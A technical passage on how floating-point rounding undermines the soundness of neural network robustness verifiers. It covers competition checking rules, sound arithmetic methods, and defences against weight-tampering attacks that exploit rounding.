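An unsuccessful search covers a tiny fraction of the region. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by one brightness level moves it a Euclidean distance of 28/255, or about 0.11. The region of radius 0.3 therefore contains at least 2^784 images, or roughly 10^236, even if each pixel can change in only one direction. Murray's program examined at most 1,000 images per test image. He calls the search incomplete and draws no conclusion about an image when the search fails.

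Strong attacks can also miss counterexamples that exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests whether verifiers are sound, using networks with deliberately planted counterexamples. It includes only counterexamples that several strong attacks failed to find, and 22 of its 26 networks still have at least seven. These hidden counterexamples tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, where rounding also matters most. An engineer can run a verifier on these networks before trusting it. If the verifier certifies a region that contains a planted counterexample, it has made an error.

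A negative result is more informative if the search has already found rounding errors in easier cases, such as the borderline images or tiny radii that Jia and Rinard and Murray tried first. If it finds errors there but not at the operating radius, that is reasonable evidence of a comfortable margin for that network, set of test images and execution. If it finds none in either case, the search may be too weak.

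Murray converts every candidate counterexample to the executed network's number format before checking it, because a float64 counterexample may disappear when rounded to float32. He compares squared distances as exact fractions to avoid rounding a square root. His attack locates the decision boundary with the machine-learning library TensorFlow, but he checks the result with a separate float32 program because the two place the boundary slightly differently. An engineer testing a deployed system should check candidates with the deployed software itself, using its usual hardware and batch sizes. If that software can return different results for the same input, the engineer should also repeat the run and record how often the counterexample appears.

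### Verifying a slightly larger region

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying robustness for a slightly larger ε than the one claimed provides no guarantee. An engineer might, for example, verify a network for ε = 0.1 and claim robustness only for 0.09999, hoping that the difference will cover any rounding error. But there is no limit on how far the true robust radius may lie below the one that an unsound verifier reports. They note that other researchers had seen MIPVerify return invalid numbers on pruned networks (networks with some weights removed), an error that no small adjustment of ε would cover.

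The remedy fails on the example from the first section, where the margin is ((2^24 + x) − 2^24) − 0.25, x₀ = 0.75 and the claimed ε is 0.25. Over the reals the margin is x − 0.25, so an exact verifier can certify any ε below 0.5, almost twice the claim. In float32, evaluated from left to right, the margin is −0.25 at x₀ itself, so the claim is false for every radius, however small.

Verifying a larger region is an unreliable remedy even for less extreme networks, because it adds safety only if the margin falls steeply enough towards the region's edge. With the margin x − 0.3 from the one-pixel example, verifying an extra 10^-5 ensures a margin of at least 10^-5 inside the original region. If the margin is instead 0.001(x − 0.3), every real-number classification stays the same, but the extra 10^-5 ensures a margin of only 10^-8, which is smaller than the error from rounding a single float32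 score near 1. The right amount to add therefore depends on the slope of the margin, which the verifier doesn't report.

Jin and colleagues tested the equivalent remedy of subtracting a fixed amount from a computed radius. They constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 did not help. The example is extreme, because the radius was above 10^16 and the relative error was tiny, but it shows that no fixed subtraction works in general. They also found that the error depends on the number of input features and operations.

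A small extra ε would probably remove most false certificates for an ordinarily trained float32 network, since Murray found them only at radii up to 2 × 10^-6. But that is a judgement about typical networks, and a safety case needs one about the specific network being verified. A better version of the remedy requires the margin to exceed a positive threshold instead of zero. The threshold is still a guess without a proven deviation bound, but if it is at least as large as such a bound and the verifier's own arithmetic is sound, the result is a proof.

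### How the competition checks counterexamples

The organizers of VNN-COMP face the same problem when they check counterexamples. If one verifier answers "true" and another "false", the one that answered "false" must submit a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. Since floating-point results vary, they have to decide how close the output must be to a violation for the counterexample to count.

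*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the evaluation machine. It therefore gives two sets of scores, one with no tolerance and one that accepts counterexamples whose outputs come within 10^-6 of a violation. With the tolerance, incorrect results in the main track rose from 62 to 495, of which 437 came from a single tool, SobolBox. All the additional errors were "true" answers contradicted by a newly accepted counterexample. NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

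The higher number isn't necessarily the more accurate one. An input whose output comes within 10^-6 of a violation may not violate the property at all, so a tolerance can turn a correct proof into an error. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026 to prevent this. A counterexample must now lie inside the input region with no tolerance. The organizers run it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX models, on a CPU, and ignore any output that the tool reported. They then distinguish three outcomes:

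| Output in the reference run | Points for the "false" answer | Effect on tools that answered "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | They lose 150 points |
| Misses a violation by at most 10^-4 | 10 | None |
| Misses by more than 10^-4 | −150 | None |

Suppose a property requires a positive margin and the submitted input gives 0.00005 in the reference run. The tool that answered "false" and the tool that answered "true" both receive 10 points. This is sensible for a contest, because neither answer can be proved wrong at that precision, but it doesn't tell a safety engineer whether the property holds. The false certificates that Jia and Rinard found could easily be cases like this, since an input that a GPU narrowly misclassifies may give a small positive margin on the reference CPU.

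The organizers acknowledge that the exact check also has limits. The reference run is itself a floating-point computation, so a verifier that is right about the real-number function could lose 150 points because rounding in ONNX Runtime leads to the opposite verdict. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but it still depends on the implementation. The hardware can also vary, because the run uses the CPU of whichever machine type the team chose.

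Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the 2026 main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and an early prototype called Agate had 955. These counts don't separate rounding from ordinary programming errors. The organizers check "true" answers only against counterexamples found by competitors, so the counts also miss every false certificate for which no competitor found one. In the long term, the organizers want verifiers to submit a proof with each "true" answer.

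## Keeping the verifier's own arithmetic sound

A verifier that computes in floating point can still prove facts about the real-number function if its own rounding errors only loosen its bounds. Interval arithmetic is the simplest example of how to ensure this.

### Rounding outward

Outward rounding is practical because processors can round down or up as well as to the nearest number. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

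x + y lies in [a + c rounded down, b + d rounded up]

x − y lies in [a − d rounded down, b − c rounded up]

Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, list rules for computing sound ranges for all the basic operations. To multiply a value x in the range [a, b] by a fixed weight w, the verifier computes wa and wb, then rounds the smaller down and the larger up. ReLU needs no rounding, because max(0, a) returns one of its two arguments. The verifier also has to round the ends of the input region outward. The range at every step, including the last, then contains the exact value.

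In the running example, the margin is (2^24 + x) − 2^24 with x in [0.5, 1]. In float32, the lower bound 2^24 + 0.5 rounds down to 2^24, and the upper bound 2^24 + 1 rounds up to 2^24 + 2. Subtracting 2^24 gives [0, 2], which contains the real range [0.5, 1]. Rounding the bounds this way also removes the false certificate for the margin 0.25 − ((2^24 + x) − 2^24). The computed range becomes [−1.75, 0.25], so the verifier returns "unknown".

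Rounding interval bounds outward makes some true properties unprovable. For x in [0.5, 1], the margin ((2^24 + x) − 2^24) − 0.25 is at least 0.25 over the reals, but float32 intervals give [−0.25, 1.75]. The verifier can recover the proof by computing in float64, where the range before the last subtraction is exactly [0.5, 1], or by cancelling the two large terms first. A verifier of the real-number function may add in whichever order gives the tightest range, but a verifier of one fixed execution must follow that execution's order.

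Outward rounding can also be slow. On a CPU, the program has to switch modes to change the rounding direction, and Tsao and Talbot blame frequent switching for the poor speed of PyRAT, a verifier that rounds outward on CPUs. PyRAT's GPU version lacks the guarantee because it uses PyTorch, which doesn't let users control the rounding direction.

### Splitting the input region

Plain intervals are too loose for most networks even without rounding. JET, a GPU solver that Tsao and Talbot presented at a workshop in 2026, compensates by splitting the input region into smaller boxes. It treats the network and the negated property as constraints and narrows the ranges from inputs to outputs and back. If y = x₁ + x₂, for instance, then y ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.4 imply x₁ ≤ 0.6. An empty range proves that the box contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the midpoint, and if that isn't a counterexample,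 it halves the widest input range and repeats the process on both halves. It gives up on boxes narrower than 10^-6.

Splitting the input interval tightens bounds that are loose because dependencies were ignored, but it can't remove rounding error. In the running example, the float32 lower bound stays at 0 however small a piece of [0.5, 1] the solver examines, because 2^24 + x rounds down to 2^24 for every x in that interval.

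Tsao and Talbot ran JET and four other verifiers on nine instances of SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark designed to expose incorrect verifiers. Each network has one hidden layer, and each run had a five-minute limit. JET found counterexamples for two instances and did not settle the other seven. On the same two instances, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU wrongly returned "true".

The test left out the attacks that these tools normally run first. With its usual settings, α,β-CROWN made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, which is plausible, but an ordinary bug would look the same. PyRAT's CPU version rounds outward, so its results could have distinguished rounding from a bug, but it timed out on both instances.

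### Symbolic bounds

Methods that bound neurons by straight lines must account for rounding in their coefficients as well as in their values. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits, and a network computes h = 0.333x and then y = 0.667h − 0.222x, with x in [0, 1]. Substituting h gives x the coefficient 0.222111 − 0.222 = 0.000111, so y can be as large as 0.000111. A verifier that rounds to nearest stores the product 0.222111 as 0.222, gets a coefficient of 0, and certifies the false property y ≤ 0.

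Antoine Miné solved this problem in 2004, in work on conventional floating-point programs, by making each coefficient a range. The product becomes [0.222, 0.223], and the coefficient of x becomes [0, 0.001]. The verifier then computes that y lies in [0, 0.001], so it correctly does not certify y ≤ 0. Plain interval arithmetic does not track the link between h and x, so it gives the much wider range [−0.222, 0.223].

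Miné's linear forms can also describe rounding in the program under analysis. If a program computes 3x with relative error at most u, the exact product has the form 3x, and the computed one has the form [3 − 3u, 3 + 3u]·x plus a tiny constant range for results near zero. These ranges describe the program's execution, whereas the earlier ones keep the verifier's own arithmetic sound.

Two verifiers from ETH Zurich adopted this approach. DeepZ (2018) writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, and turns the constant and weights into ranges. DeepPoly (2019) bounds each neuron above and below, both with linear expressions and with plain numbers. When it substitutes the expressions back to the input to find an upper bound, it uses an earlier neuron's upper expression if the coefficient is positive and its lower one if the coefficient is negative. If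 the coefficient is a range that includes both signs, such as [−0.001, 0.002], a verifier can safely multiply it by the earlier neuron's numerical range and add the result to the constant, but that term then loses its link to the input.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly's method on a GPU. Each substitution is a matrix multiplication, but GPUPoly can't use the standard fast routines because every entry is a range. Multiplying two ranges takes four ordinary multiplications, and each sum needs a separate total for each end of the range. According to Murray's description of the source code, GPUPoly rounds each product to nearest, moves the result outward to the next floating-point number, and adds it to the total, again rounding outward. The nearest number is at most half a step from the exact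 product, so moving one full step outward always keeps the exact product inside the range.

GPUPoly scales despite this extra work. Müller and colleagues report proving robustness for a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. Lost certificates can be a bigger problem than the added computation, because ranges widen at every substitution. Murray found this loss severe in float32 on most networks he tried.

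Müller and colleagues also claim that GPUPoly's bounds cover every result a floating-point execution can produce, under any rounding mode and order of operations. Its treatment of products partly achieves this, but Szász and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind can miss executed values. Outward rounding is still enough to keep the bounds sound for the real-number function.

### Linear and integer programming

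A verifier that relies on a MILP solver inherits the solver's tolerances, which in commercial solvers typically allow conditions to be violated by up to 10^-6. Some of these tolerances are harmless to soundness. For example, if the solver lets a neuron slightly violate its constraints, it searches a larger set than it should and may report a spurious counterexample. The tolerance in the optimality test is more dangerous to soundness.

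Suppose the margin is 0.05 − 10^-7·t, where t is a neuron's output and ranges from 0 to 1,000,000. The true minimum is −0.05, at the largest t. The solver might start at t = 0, where the margin is 0.05. To check whether raising t would lower the margin, it computes the slope, −10^-7, and treats it as zero because it is within the tolerance. It can then report a minimum of 0.05, and the verifier issues a false certificate. A solver can also discard a branch that it wrongly classifies as infeasible, or stop while its lower bound is still below its best solution.

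Tsao and Talbot offer different evidence against MILP solvers. They gave Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, a system of six equations in sines and cosines, and three of the six values it returned fell outside the ranges that an interval solver had computed. But the discrepancies are only about 10^-14, and the system isn't a ReLU network. The example confirms that Gurobi's solutions are approximate, as its tolerances already imply, but doesn't show Gurobi missing a counterexample.

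Neumaier and Shcherbina showed in 2004 how to extract a guaranteed bound from an approximate solver. Suppose the problem is to minimize c·z subject to Az ≥ b, with each variable z_j in a known range [l_j, u_j]. Besides its solution, a linear programming solver returns a list of multipliers y, one for each constraint. For any y without negative entries, let r = c − Aᵀy. Then every permitted z satisfies

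c·z = y·(Az) + r·z ≥ y·b + Σ min(r_j·l_j, r_j·u_j)

The inequality holds for any nonnegative y, even an inaccurate one, because Az ≥ b and each r_j·z_j is smallest at one end of the range. The verifier can therefore take the solver's y, replace any negative entries with zero, and evaluate the right-hand side with outward rounding. If y is good, r is nearly zero and the bound is almost as tight as the solver's, while a worse y only loosens the bound. In the example, the only constraint is the range of t, so r = −10^-7 and the safe bound is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, which prevents the false certificate.

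The calculation takes far less time than solving the linear program, and bound propagation has usually supplied the necessary ranges already. With integer variables, however, the verifier needs a safe bound for every branch the solver discards. The solver may also have simplified the problem or added constraints, and those steps must be made safe too. This is difficult from outside a commercial solver, and easier for a verifier that does its own branching.

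Exact rational solvers avoid rounding by computing with fractions, but the fractions take more bits to store as the calculation proceeds. The product of two 24-bit numbers can need 48 bits, and the divisions in the simplex method produce ever larger denominators. Practical exact solvers, such as the exact version of SCIP, therefore do most of the search in floating point, using safe bounds where possible and fractions where necessary.

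### Proofs that another program checks

Setting c = 0 in the formula gives a lower bound on zero. If that bound is positive, the constraints contradict each other, and the multipliers y are a short proof of the contradiction. A separate program can check this proof with exact fractions, so we don't have to trust the solver that found it.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, in 2022. Suppose the margin is m = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [0, 1], and a counterexample needs m ≤ 0. Then m − x₁ + x₂ must equal 0, but the bounds allow at most 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, so there is no counterexample. In a real network, the proof has to show how to combine thousands of equations to reach such a contradiction. When Marabou splits a ReLU into its two cases, the proof branches too, and each branch needs its own contradiction. The proof must also justify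 any bounds that Marabou tightened along the way.

The first checker was a C++ program, which could contain errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. A user who runs this checker no longer has to trust Marabou's search or its floating-point arithmetic. If rounding has made a multiplier too inaccurate, the checker rejects the proof, and the user gets no certificate instead of a false one. The user must still check that the constraints given to the checker describe the intended network and property.

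### A formally verified certifier

Another option is to prove the verifier's own code correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times the effort of writing it. They therefore chose a test that needs little code, comparing each margin with Lε.

To compute L, its limit on the margin's rate of change, the certifier first finds the operator norm of each hidden layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the certifier can then multiply these norms by the length of the difference between the two competing classes' weight vectors in the last layer. If two hidden layers have norms 2 and 3 and that difference has length 1.5, then L = 9, and certifying ε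 = 0.1 requires a margin above 0.9.

An earlier implementation by Leino and colleagues (2021) estimated the norms by power iteration, which applies the matrix repeatedly to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector stretches by more than the norm, so this estimate approaches the norm from below. So even in exact arithmetic, L can be too small and the certificate can be false.

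Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, whose norm is the square of M's norm, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm, and takes n square roots to undo the squaring. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the bound is 1.41 with no iterations, 1.19 after one, and 1.00008 after twelve.

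The certifier is written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a formal specification. Dafny represents real numbers as fractions of unlimited precision, so there is no rounding. A square root is often irrational, so the program uses a fraction that is provably at least as large. Heron's method yields such fractions. Starting from 2, it approximates √2 by 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408, all slightly too large.

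The project also uncovered three flaws in the program by Leino and colleagues:

- A bug made L far too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those of the next, which leaves the function unchanged. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 images, they found a counterexample at that distance.
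- Another bug certified any output in which all scores were equal, at every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input.
- Rounding produced L = 0 for networks with very tiny weights.

Outward rounding would have prevented only the third flaw. The new certifier excludes all three.

Exact fractions made the norms very slow to compute. Twelve squarings can turn a 24-bit entry into one of nearly 100,000 bits, so the certifier shortens the numbers after each step and adds the resulting error to its bound. Even so, the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray instead runs the matrix multiplications in float64 and uses exact fractions to track the errors. For each product AᵀA, he adds a proven limit on the rounding error, which for sums of 3,072 terms is about 3 × 10^-13 times the squared Frobenius norm of A. All the norms of the CIFAR-10 network then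 take 19.5 seconds, and each bound is within 3.5 parts in 10^11 of the exact-fraction one. There is a machine-checked proof of the theory but not of the Python program that implements it.

The plain Frobenius norm would be sound and even faster to compute, but on these networks it overestimates each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over all the layers, the overestimate reaches a factor of 10^4 to 10^10, so the certifier would certify nothing.

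### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a different kind of classifier, one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier is robust within a Euclidean distance of σΦ^-1(p), where Φ^-1 is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this is about 0.64. The program can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong.

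The theorem allows any base classifier, including a network that runs in floating point, so rounding inside the network does no harm. The problem is rounding when the noise is added. With real Gaussian noise, a noisy value can come from any original image, but rounded sums can reveal information about the original. Suppose float32 noise is added to a single pixel and the noisy value is between 0.25 and 0.5. If the pixel was 0, the noisy value can be any multiple of 2^-25 in that range. If the pixel was 1, the noise lies between −0.75 and −0.5, where float32 numbers are multiples of 2^-24, so the noisy value is always an even multiple of 2^-25. A base classifier that reads the last binary digit can partly tell the two pixels apart, in a way that the theorem rules out.

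Voráček and Hein (2023) exploited this effect to obtain a certified radius of 1.26 around a point with a counterexample at distance 0.8. They also constructed false certificates for CIFAR-10. These examples need a base classifier that detects such traces, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce one.

Their repair relies on the fact that stored images lie on a grid of brightness levels. The program draws noise in whole grid steps, with the probabilities that rounding a Gaussian would give, and adds it in integer arithmetic. This is equivalent to adding real Gaussian noise and then rounding to the grid. The rounding can count as part of the base classifier, so the original theorem applies. Voráček and Hein report essentially the same speed and certificates as the usual method for the standard classifiers they tested.

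### What interval bounds can represent

Provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the best stay below 63%, while ordinary networks exceed 99%, according to Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proves that floating-point networks that interval arithmetic can analyse are not inherently limited.

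They prove that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network exactly computes the function's rounded version, and interval arithmetic on that network returns the exact minimum and maximum over every box of inputs. So for any robust classifier, some network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic alone. The theorem covers ReLU and most other common activation functions. It even covers networks with no activation function, which could compute only affine functions in real arithmetic, because floating-point rounding makes them nonlinear.

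The intervals in this theorem differ from those in the rest of this section. Hwang and colleagues round both ends to nearest and add in a fixed order, because they want to enclose what the network computes in floating point. In the running example, their method gives [0, 0], which contains the float32 result but none of the real range [0.5, 1].

The theorem also doesn't show how to find a useful network. The construction includes a separate subnetwork for every box of inputs on which the function reaches a given value. A float32 image with 784 pixels has more than 10^7,000 possible values, so nobody could build the network, and there is no reason to expect training to find a smaller one with the same property. The theorem doesn't make an existing network easier to verify either.

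### What each tool guarantees

| Tool | What it is sound for | On whose statement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ and DeepPoly | The real-number function and floating-point execution | Murray; Hwang and colleagues for floating point |
| GPUPoly | The real-number function; also every execution in the precision of the analysis, which Szász and colleagues dispute | Müller and colleagues |
| PyRAT on a CPU | The real-number function | Tsao and Talbot |
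| PyRAT on a GPU | No guarantee once its own arithmetic rounds | Tsao and Talbot |
| JET | The real-number function | Tsao and Talbot, its developers |
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | The real-number function, for each proof that the checker accepts | Desmartin and colleagues, with a machine-checked proof |
| The Dafny certifier | The real-number function | Tobler and colleagues, with a machine-checked proof |
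| Smoothing with noise in grid steps | The smoothed classifier, except with a small chosen probability | Voráček and Hein |
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, and Marabou without a proof check | The real-number function, but only if their own arithmetic were exact | Murray |

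## Checking a network whose weights may have been tampered with

In Murray's tests on ordinarily trained float32 networks, no search refuted a certificate at a standard radius, because the margins were far larger than the rounding errors. That result is weak evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier, who may have chosen the weights to make rounding matter. Jia and Rinard describe an organisation that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept such a network. The supplier can study the verifier in advance and needs only one set of weights that the verifier gets wrong.

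A rounding error is small only relative to the numbers that produce it, and the supplier chooses those numbers. In the running example, float32 returns 0 for (2^24 + x) − 2^24, an error of at most 1. Multiplying all three terms by 1,024 gives (2^34 + 1,024x) − 2^34, which still returns 0, so the error can be as large as 1,024. Float32 numbers go up to about 10^38, so no fixed safety allowance covers every network. An engineer who trusts a network can reasonably ask how likely a false certificate is, but a verifier checking a supplied network has to make false certificates impossible.

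### A sum that the solver gets wrong

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network to defeat MIPVerify, the MILP verifier that Jia and Rinard also attacked. The network relies on the sum ω + 1 − ω in float64, where numbers above 2^53 are at least 2 apart. If ω is 2^54 or more, adding 1 to it changes nothing, so the sum is 0 when computed from left to right but 1 when the 1 is added last.

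Their simplest network has a single input x between 0 and 1. One neuron receives ω, −ω and a bias of 1 when x is below 0.5, and a large negative total when x is clearly above 0.5. The network adds the bias last, so this neuron outputs 1 on the lower half of the range and 0 on the upper half, just as it would in real-number arithmetic. The predicted class depends on this neuron, so it changes near x = 0.5.

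Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether the class predicted at x = 0.75 holds over the whole range. They tried 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, with 500 random values of another weight for each, and ran three solvers. The property is false, but MIPVerify certified it every time. A MILP solver rearranges the problem in ways the user can't control, and in these runs it lost the 1 to rounding.

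They then used the same sum in an MNIST classifier that shifts its answer to the next digit whenever the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, and ε was 0.1, so every certified region contains images with a shifted answer. The correct adversarial error (the share of test images for which the region contains a misclassified input) is therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

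These certificates are false for the real-number function as well as for the execution, since the harmful rounding happens inside the solver. A verifier with sound arithmetic of its own should therefore avoid them. Zombori and colleagues also tried four other verifiers, in tests that they call preliminary:

| Verifier | One-input network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct in every setting | Could not process it |
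| Neurify | Wrong for radii above about 0.85 | Certified all 1,000 images |
| nnenum | Correct, but wrong on a slightly changed version | Certified 180 of 980 images, undecided on 800 |
| RefinePoly | Not run | Certified 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |

ReluVal, the only one of these verifiers with no recorded error, widens its intervals by a fixed constant, but Zombori and colleagues expect that someone could design a network to defeat that too. Neurify's bounds included infinite and undefined values, so an ordinary bug may have caused its errors. RefinePoly's result is more worrying because RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly, whose developers claim it is sound for floating point. Tsao and Talbot warn that adding a MILP solver to DeepPoly, as RefinePoly does, can lose this guarantee.

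Ordinary adversarial attacks were better than MIPVerify at exposing the MNIST network. One attack found counterexamples for over 30% of the images and another for over 90%. But with a more complicated trigger, both success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the original classifier. Finding few counterexamples with such attacks therefore isn't evidence that a supplied network is safe.

### Slightly perturbing the weights

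Zombori and colleagues propose the simple defence of randomly changing every weight w by up to ε|w| before verification (this ε is unrelated to the radius). For ω = 2^54 and ε = 10^-9, each large term can move by about 18 million. The two terms then no longer cancel, and the bias of 1 becomes negligible. In about half of all cases, their sum is negative and the neuron stays off for every input. In the other half, the neuron's output when x is below 0.5 is positive and too large for any solver to lose to rounding. The solver's result therefore matches the running network's in both cases.

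The defence has almost no effect on a network that hasn't been tampered with. The original MNIST classifier kept its 98.11% accuracy at ε = 10^-9, and MIPVerify gave the same verdict as before on every test image. Even at ε = 0.01, the original's accuracy was 98.11%, while the altered classifier's fell to 37.44%. An engineer could use this difference as a quick screening test, although a supplier who knows about the test could try to build an altered network that passes it.

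The defence works less well on the altered MNIST classifier than on the one-input networks. Zombori and colleagues selected perturbations that left the altered behaviour intact, then ran MIPVerify again. It detected that behaviour for 98.3% of test images at ε = 10^-9, 91.03% at 10^-6 and 75.85% at 10^-3. The correct figure was 100% at all three values. They suggest repeating the verification with new random perturbations, or approving the perturbed copy instead of the original. The second option protects users only if they run the perturbed copy.

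The choice of ε also depends on the number format. Zombori and colleagues assume that the solver and the network both use float64. Neighbouring float32 numbers differ by at least 6 × 10^-8 of their size, so a relative perturbation of 10^-9 disappears when the weights are stored in float32. An attack on a float32 network can also exploit rounding with constants as small as 2^24, and changing those by more than 100 requires an ε of about 10^-5. Zombori and colleagues present the method as a defence against their own attack and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

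### Layers that the verifier merges

Jia and Rinard's network for defeating CROWN exploits the way verifiers merge layers. Over the reals, two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one layer whose weights are the product of theirs. When a verifier proves that a ReLU is active throughout the region, it can treat that ReLU as y = x and merge its layer with the next, which saves a lot of computation. The running network still computes the layers separately and rounds after every operation, so its results differ slightly from those of the merged layer.

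The network has two classes. The first scores u, the output of a ReLU neuron, and the second always scores 10^-7. Jia and Rinard set this neuron's bias as high as they could while keeping u at 0 for every input in the region. All the earlier ReLUs are active throughout the region, so CROWN can merge their layers. It proved that u never exceeds 0 and certified the second class with a margin of 10^-7.

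To refute the certificate, Jia and Rinard started from the corner of the region where the input to the last neuron is highest, then made small random changes, as in their attack on MIPVerify. They found misclassified inputs with all five implementations of convolution, and in each case rounding had raised u above 10^-7.

A fixed margin threshold gives no protection against someone who controls the weights. A verifier that required a margin of, say, 0.001 would have rejected this network, but the supplier can multiply both scores by 10^7. This raises the margin to 1 without changing any real-number classification, and the rounding error grows by the same factor.

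### Large biases that cancel

Murray altered trained networks to mislead a certifier that has no rounding errors of its own, the exact-fraction program by Tobler and colleagues. He added a bias of 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer biases that subtract the effect again. Over the reals the scores stay almost the same. (They change slightly because the large bias keeps every ReLU in that layer active.)

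In float32, numbers near 0.3 are about 3 × 10^-8 apart, but numbers near 10^6 are 1/16 apart. A neuron that should output 10^6 + 0.30 therefore outputs 10^6 + 0.3125. The output layer then multiplies hundreds of such values by its weights and adds them up, rounding each time at a similarly coarse scale. Subtracting the large constant leaves a small score that still contains the accumulated errors. Murray found that these errors were about a million times larger than in the original network.

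Adding a constant to a neuron doesn't affect how fast the margins change with the input, so L, the certifier's limit on that rate, stays the same, and the certifier accepts nearly the same images as before. Murray then repeated his search for 8-bit counterexamples at the standard radii:

| Network | Bias | Radius (Euclidean) | Certified images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
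| MNIST | 10^6 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 × 10^6 | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 10^6 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network still classifies 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the other two altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an accuracy test would not raise suspicion. The counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples.

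Slightly perturbing the weights wouldn't help here, because the values in the last hidden layer would stay near 10^6, where float32 rounds just as coarsely as before. Outward rounding wouldn't help either, because it covers only the certifier's own rounding errors, and this certifier makes none. Murray's own certifier, which adds a deviation bound for the execution, rejects every refuted certificate. At the standard radii it certifies no images on the altered networks, which is reasonable when rounding errors are this large.

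### Intervals in a different order

Szász and colleagues distinguish "theoretical" soundness, which holds for the real-number function, from "practical" soundness, which holds for every execution that the environment allows. They prove that interval arithmetic can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Whether it is practically sound depends on the summation order.

If the verifier computes its intervals in the machine's own order and number format, they contain each of the machine's partial sums, and so its result, by the induction argument for a fixed execution. If the verifier uses a different order, this argument fails at the first step where the two compute different partial sums, because the verifier has no interval for the machine's partial sum.

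The running example shows how the result can then fall outside the interval. Here x again lies in [0.5, 1], and both the verifier and the network use float32:

| Order of addition | Verifier's interval | Executed result at x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| (2^24 + x) − 2^24 | [0, 2] | 0 |
| (x − 2^24) + 2^24 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| (2^24 − 2^24) + x | [0.5, 1] | 0.75 |

Each interval contains the result in its row. But a verifier that adds the large terms first gets [0.5, 1] and certifies a positive margin, while a machine that adds from left to right returns 0. Outward rounding doesn't widen the verifier's interval, because no step of its calculation needs rounding in this order.

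The other two intervals would each have covered all three results, but only because they happen to be wide enough. Symbolic methods can miss executed results in the same way, because they collect each input's coefficients and add the constants together. In this example, a symbolic verifier cancels the two large constants and is left with x, unless it includes separate terms for rounding during execution.

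The interval can also fail to contain the network's result if the verifier uses a different number format. In float64, the interval computed from left to right is exactly [0.5, 1], so a float64 verifier misses the float32 result of 0 even though it follows the correct order. The opposite mismatch is safe if the verifier computes in float32 with outward rounding and follows the order of a float64 network. Its intervals then contain the float64 results, because every float32 bound is also a float64 number and rounding to float64 never moves a value past it. Zombori and colleagues considered giving the solver more precision than the network as a defence, but warned that a supplier could then exploit a rounding error that only the network makes.

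### Networks that recognise their environment

Szász and colleagues turned these two mismatches into attacks by building networks that detect how the machine computes and behave differently depending on the result. To detect precision, a network can compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right, which gives 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) illustrates how to detect summation order by adding 2^53, 1 and 1 in float64, then subtracting 2^53. The result is 0 if the machine adds the 1s to 2^53 one at a time, and 2 if it adds them to each other first. The order may differ between a CPU and a GPU, so such a network can behave well on the evaluator's computer and badly on the customer's.

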